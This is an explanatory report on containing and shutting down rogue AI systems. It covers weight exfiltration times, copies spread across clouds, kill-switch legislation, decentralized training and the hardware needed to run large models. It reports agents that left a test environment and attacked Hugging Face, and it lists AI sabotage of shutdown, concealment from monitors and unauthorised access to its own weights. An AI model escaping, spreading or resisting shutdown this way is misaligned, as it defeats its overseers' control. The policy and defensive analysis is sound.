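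The same plan fails without the egress limit, because copying the weights at 1 gigabit per second takes only about 2.2 hours. OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping their tests after the alert on 19 July, even though they didn't need a judge's approval. Behind an air gap, the system can't copy itself over a network, so the time available depends on how soon it can get someone to carry out a disk. A kill switch is therefore much more useful at a site that already restricts what data can leave.

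Now suppose the system has copies on several clouds. It has already re-established itself, so the original deadline has passed. The remaining question is whether people can stop every copy before a surviving one starts a replacement. If the survivor has the weights and an account for renting machines, that might take an hour. Suppose there are four providers, each with a 90 per cent chance of stopping its copy within the hour. If those chances are independent, all four will succeed in time with a probability of

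0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 66 per cent. With ten providers, it falls to about 35 per cent. Both figures assume that somebody knows about every copy. If one copy goes unnoticed, acting faster against the others won't help.

The right defence also depends on what the system has to move. An agent that uses a provider's model over the internet may consist of only a small program and some credentials, which it could copy in seconds. But all its copies would depend on that provider, which could cut them off if it could recognise them. An agent that takes the weights with it needs much more time, as well as suitable hardware at the other end, but no provider can revoke its access to the model afterwards. Central control is therefore a good defence against agents that depend on a hosted model, but a model that might copy its own weights has to be isolated before it tries to do so.

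### After a system has spread

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. An accident might involve many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise. Disconnecting the agents from each other should end the incident, so the paper recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge.

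Gruetzemacher recommends a planned escalation against an adversarial system, which adapts to what responders do. Responders would start with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, then shut down networks and deny the system computing power. In the most severe class, they would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Responders may not be able to tell which kind of incident they face. OpenAI's July incident began with a badly isolated service, which looks like an accident, but the agents got back onto the internet soon after the company rebuilt the service. To prevent this sort of relapse, Gruetzemacher warns that responders have to remove the threat before they relax containment, because a contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices or might persuade somebody to restart it.

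In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examined three options that might remain against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue system. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area.

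The side effects of shutting down an AI that has spread across many machines could be worse than the incident itself. An electromagnetic pulse powerful enough to disable data centres would also threaten hospitals and water systems. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment on an enormous scale, and that losing digital infrastructure could wreck supply chains. An internet shutdown would separate the copies of the AI, but each could keep running on its own machine. Using specialised AI tools against the AI might do the least damage, but people would have to trust them just after losing control of another AI. These drawbacks are a strong reason to stop a system while it is still in one place.

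Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about preparing in advance. The proposals build on work by Vermeer and another RAND researcher, Heitzenrater, that relies on physical and mathematical limits even a superintelligent system could not get around. Security engineers would use these limits to block one method of attack after another (an air gap is a simple example), until a hostile AI had to depend on methods that often fail or attract attention, such as persuading people.

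Governments can also make a shutdown less harmful by protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders would then be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher thinks this might deter an AI that was weighing its chances of taking control, though that is speculative.

Governments might instead agree to halt dangerous AI work before it gets out of control. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready the necessary technology is. They see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting AI work across a whole data centre, for example with kill switches for its chips. Moving AI computing into a few registered data centres would take significant effort. They give their lowest rating, for technology without a functional prototype, to controls on consumer hardware and to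 chips that can verify their own location.

These ratings of the technology are preliminary, and rival governments might refuse even the measures rated easy. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because it will become harder with time.

### Kill-switch bills and orders

An early California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to fully shut down the copies they controlled. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

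Newsom returned to the idea two years later, issuing an executive order on 18 September 2026 that called for recommendations on AI oversight, including a possible kill switch. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The proposals before them included requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff and placing independent inspectors inside AI companies. At that stage the panel had not made its recommendations.

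The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the government power to order a shutdown. It covers AI systems developed using computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and applies to companies that offer such a system to others as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

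Any of four kinds of incident could trigger an order:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

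The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could then order any proportionate action, and the company would have to preserve the weights and records and confirm that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

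Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to keep its model running while it fought the order. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take a company to court.

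Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to have a working way to stop their own models. But it doesn't cover networks, electricity or data centre landlords, so it mainly strengthens the second and third rungs of the ladder. It probably wouldn't help in the paper's main example, because the mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from its agent, and the developer has no control over the copy that has gone wrong.

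The bill might not have covered OpenAI's July incident either, because it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left their test environment. Congress could settle this by applying the exclusion only while a test stays inside its intended environment.

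Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That may be reasonable for a detailed account of what happened, but it is far too slow for an emergency. An agent could move its weights over a fast connection in a few hours, before the official who could order a shutdown had heard about the incident.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 (Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Two weeks later, Lieu said that hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still counted it among several proposals, along with a Senate bill, S. 5417, and kill-switch legislation from Representative Kean.

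### False alarms, abuse of power and dependence

A company can decide on a shutdown faster by letting software make the decision. Since the July incident, OpenAI has set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The obvious risk is false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000. The monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

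Whether about 100 alarms a day are tolerable depends on what each one stops. Pausing one agent for a few minutes does very little harm, so a company can automate that and accept many mistakes. Withdrawing the whole model each time would repeatedly cut off its customers. Narrow, reversible actions are therefore the best candidates for automation, while people should decide on broad ones unless there is very strong evidence that people can't act in time.

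The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory kill switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. For example, an attacker could gain control of the switch and turn off a model that hospitals or power companies rely on. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve a broad shutdown, though collecting approvals takes time.

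A government could also use shutdown orders to punish a company it disliked. This is a realistic concern, since a federal court found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary who issued an order would also decide whether to reconsider it. The pursuit of an unintended goal is also a very broad trigger, because it requires no minimum harm and could describe a coding agent that changed its own permissions to finish a task.

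Supporters can fairly answer that the Secretary must act proportionately and report each order to Congress, and that automatically suspending an order during an appeal would defeat its purpose in a real emergency. But the bill would be safer if a broad order expired after a few days unless a court renewed it. The government could still act immediately, and a company would not have to wait through a long case to get its model back.

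Dependence on AI may be the hardest objection to answer. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would keep operating if the government shut down a model they used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. Officials may hesitate to order a shutdown they expect to hurt the public.

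The bill requires the Secretary to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version might share the fault that caused the shutdown, and a backup from another company works only if the customer has set it up beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate advises industrial plants to practise isolating their vital systems. Businesses that rely on AI could similarly switch it off for a day to see which jobs their staff can no longer do.

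## Measurements of how widely AI computing is spread

Whether anyone can isolate an AI system or turn it off depends largely on how many places it runs in. People call AI computing "distributed" when one company trains a model across several of its own data centres, when separate owners pool their machines over the internet to train a model together, or when many machines run copies of a trained model. Training a leading model still takes enormous sites with a single owner, but one server with eight chips can run the largest open model.

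### One company, several sites

The main reason to split a training run across several sites is the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, quotes the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, as saying that some locations could readily supply a data centre with one gigawatt but that it would "take some work" to supply five. A company can instead build smaller centres near power plants with spare capacity and link them. Epoch AI sketched a network of 23 large sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, and considered it technically feasible.

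Developers already train this way on a smaller scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites papers from Google's Gemini team and OpenAI as evidence that several leading models were trained in more than one data centre. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe Google's newest method, which can keep a training run going when some hardware fails. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training across sites, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. The model was small, however, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

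Linked sites are harder to isolate than a single building. The connections in Google's experiment carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 2 gigabits per second, a terabyte of weights takes about 67 minutes to transfer, so links fast enough for this kind of training are far too fast to serve as an egress limit. The run is also harder to stop because the remaining sites carry on when one loses power. An official with a court order against one building can't halt the whole run, though the company can still order all its sites to stop.

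### How training over the internet works

Computers that train a model together normally have to exchange and combine their changes to its weights after each batch of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), each exchange would take about eight days over home connections that upload at about 60 megabits per second. The whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

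DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, gets around this by making the exchanges much rarer. Douillard and other researchers introduced it in 2023, building on earlier work. It has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of local steps.
3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the last exchange.
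4. The sites average those changes, apply the average to the shared model, and start again from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and after the local steps it is 0.54 at one site and 0.52 at another. The average change is 0.03, so in the simplest version of the method both sites continue from 0.53.

In the original experiments, sites could take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. That would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. Sending each change in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to a little over a year. Later versions also send only the most important changes, or send some while training continues.

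The method wastes some computing because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. On a simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

DiLoCo also gives some idea of whether a highly secure laboratory could train a model across several buildings by carrying disks between them once a day, as the SL5 draft suggests. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 updates. If a similar run lasted 100 days, each building would take about 2,350 local steps between daily exchanges, nearly five times the 500 that worked well in DiLoCo. The idea might therefore work, but the laboratory would probably have to accept a worse model or make fewer, larger updates.

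### The gap between internet-wide and leading runs

Researchers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging their changes to the model. At the end of 2025, the largest runs of this kind, including one for a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

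A larger model trained over the internet, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, has since appeared. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that its machines spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing and compressed the model updates they sent each other 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Slow connections were therefore not much of an obstacle at that size.

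The computing power used for internet-wide training runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading runs. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends continued, internet-wide runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. It thinks they probably won't catch up this decade, because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

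In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil thought that training a leading model across ordinary computers was almost impossible, but that several small data centres might manage it. Epoch AI now considers decentralized training techniques good enough in principle, although nobody has combined all of them in one large run.

A single wealthy developer could also use these techniques to hide a training run from regulators. Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site below the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and connects the sites at 100 megabits per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth that size. These predictions come from a simulator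 that Rahman describes as mostly pessimistic about performance at untested scales. If they are right, a developer could hide a modest run quite cheaply, but hiding one close to the frontier would be a huge undertaking.

Stopping an internet-wide run could be harder than finding it. Each participant can switch off only their own machines, and the organisers have designed the software to keep working when participants leave.

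### What it takes to run a finished model

Training takes far more computing than running a model because the model has to process an enormous amount of text. A standard estimate is

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP). About a third of this arithmetic was for making predictions, and the rest was for working out how to change the weights. Running the model requires only the predictions, which take about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, so the training run used as much computing as three billion such answers.

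A machine running a very large model needs enough memory to hold the weights, and this usually sets the minimum number of chips. Take Kimi K3, which is the same size as the newer K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the main format as 4 bits per weight, or half a byte. The simple calculation is

2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. The files actually take up 1.56 terabytes, partly because some of the weights use a more precise format. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the machine has to keep all 2.8 trillion ready because different tokens need different ones.

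The smallest number of chips that could hold the weights is 1,560 gigabytes divided by the memory of each chip, rounded up. Operators need more than that because chips come in groups of eight and each conversation also takes up memory.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips to hold the weights | Chips in a working set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |

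Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* notes that eight B200 chips, with 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, have slightly too little to run Kimi K3. According to vLLM, K3 needs at least 16 B200s and barely fits on a server with eight B300s. Hyperstack, a hosting company, ran K3 on 32 older H100s, which the official instructions don't list as suitable, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. Renting all 32 chips costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

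A minimal set-up serves only a few people. Nvidia (2026) tested its own version of K3 on a server with eight B300s, with a limit of 32 requests at a time. One server would suit a small company or a criminal group, but a public service would need many.

Still, running a model of this size takes far less hardware than training does. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, more than 9,000 times as many as Hyperstack used. It put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, enough for about 490,000 groups of 32. This is only a rough indication of how many places could run such a model, because most of those chips are busy with other work and the estimate is based on their speed, not their memory. But it supports Colgan and colleagues' point that such sites are hard to find.

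### How far copies have spread

Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Few of those downloads can have been for models as large as K3. Hugging Face recorded 1,893 downloads in a month for Nvidia's version of K3, one of several.

Many people also use open models through hosting companies without downloading anything, and those companies can still police this use. In one week of November 2026, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026).

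None of these figures covers what people do with a model after they download it. A company that runs a model on its own network, or a ministry that runs one behind an air gap, has no reason to report it. The figures also exclude stolen copies of closed models, because a successful thief would not disclose the theft. Epoch AI's estimate of the chip stock covers chips from Nvidia and two large cloud companies, so it omits Chinese designs.

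### How long a closed model stays ahead

A developer can isolate its own model, but other developers may soon publish the weights of an equally capable one. Isolation can keep a capability out of general circulation only until then.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its overall capability index. The gap in capability was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, suggests that such averages may understate the lag. It found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that developers prepare their models for the public tests.

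A model's hacking ability matters more for containment than its general score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

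The most recent estimate is a little longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch AI and the institute use different tests, so the longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The lag also depends on when someone measures it. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), presumably because newer ones had come out.

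Isolation therefore seems to give a developer roughly four to ten months before open models catch up, depending on the skill and the test. Never releasing the model would add some time, since open developers could not use its answers for distillation. It might not add much, because rivals would probably release closed models of similar ability and open developers would catch up with those. All the published lags concern closed models that people outside the developer could use, so they don't show how far open models are behind the systems that laboratories keep to themselves.

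Defenders can use the delay to repair their software before attackers get the same tools without safeguards. The tools are also likely to be cheaper by then. The institute estimated that a long hacking attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

A developer that releases its model's weights can weaken a dangerous skill before release. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. This could protect people better than refusal training, which the institute says users can often reverse once they have the weights. Someone with enough data and computing power might still teach the model the skill again, and Moonshot could not stop them.

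### Which systems a developer can still isolate

An unreleased model is the easiest to air-gap because its developer has all the copies and can choose where to put them. Training may require fast links between sites, but the finished model can move to a single building. A site with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s could in principle hold thousands of copies of a model the size of K3, so the developer could still use the model heavily in its own research behind a single air gap. The main drawbacks are slower work and the loss of outside customers, though no customer would lose access they already had.

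Once a developer serves a closed model from many regions, an air gap is no longer realistic, because customers need to reach the model over a network. The developer can still guard the weights at every site and withdraw the model centrally. But each new region adds machines that hold the weights, and so another place where a thief might steal them. A developer worried about theft could use fewer, larger sites and accept somewhat slower responses for distant customers.

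A closed model that a developer licenses for private hosting can run behind an air gap, as Gemini does on some government and corporate networks. The isolation then depends on each customer, who may instead connect the model to the internet and give it tools, like the firm in Colgan and colleagues' example. Because the developer knows who its licensees are, it could require isolation in the contract and send inspectors, but neither measure would let it stop a model remotely.

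An air gap around an open-weight model contains only one user's copy, because other people can download the weights and use the same capability. Barnett and colleagues warn that once dangerous weights are public, preventing their use becomes very challenging, so the decision that matters is whether to release them.

### Concentrated chips and more efficient models

The strongest reason to think isolation will remain feasible is that advanced chips are hard to make. Barnett and colleagues say that production is concentrated in dozens of highly advanced factories, which governments could watch. Rahman says that nobody can hide a data centre big enough to train a leading model in one place, because it shows up in power use and satellite images. Running a model on a large scale also takes a lot of hardware, which is why Moonshot ran short of it after unveiling K3, as Krywko reported. A rogue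 system with eight chips could run, but it would not have the thousands of copies that make a large AI workforce powerful.

Efficiency gains are reducing the hardware needed for a given level of AI performance. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of leading systems within a year. If that trend continues, a model as capable as those that need a server with eight B300s today could run on a home computer by the end of 2027. Moonshot says K3's design uses computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. The number of chips is also growing quickly. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing would increase tenfold in two years.

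Control over chips may also become less useful to any one country. People's Daily reports that in June 2026 the Chinese company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model trained and run entirely on Chinese chips. Those chips still come from large factories, but American officials can't order those factories to stop making them.

The argument that chips keep AI computing concentrated is convincing for the newest models and for services with millions of users. Efficiency matters more for any fixed level of ability, which needs less hardware every year. The newest models can therefore stay in a few large sites while last year's abilities spread to ordinary offices. Isolation would then remain practical for each new model when it is most unfamiliar, but would be pointless as a way to contain the same abilities a year or so later.

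Regulators who want to keep the control they have should probably measure a cluster's memory as well as its speed. One proposed treaty would require registration only for clusters faster than 16 H100s. A developer could stay under that limit with 50 older A100 chips, which have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold two copies of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Rahman therefore recommends thresholds for both memory and speed.
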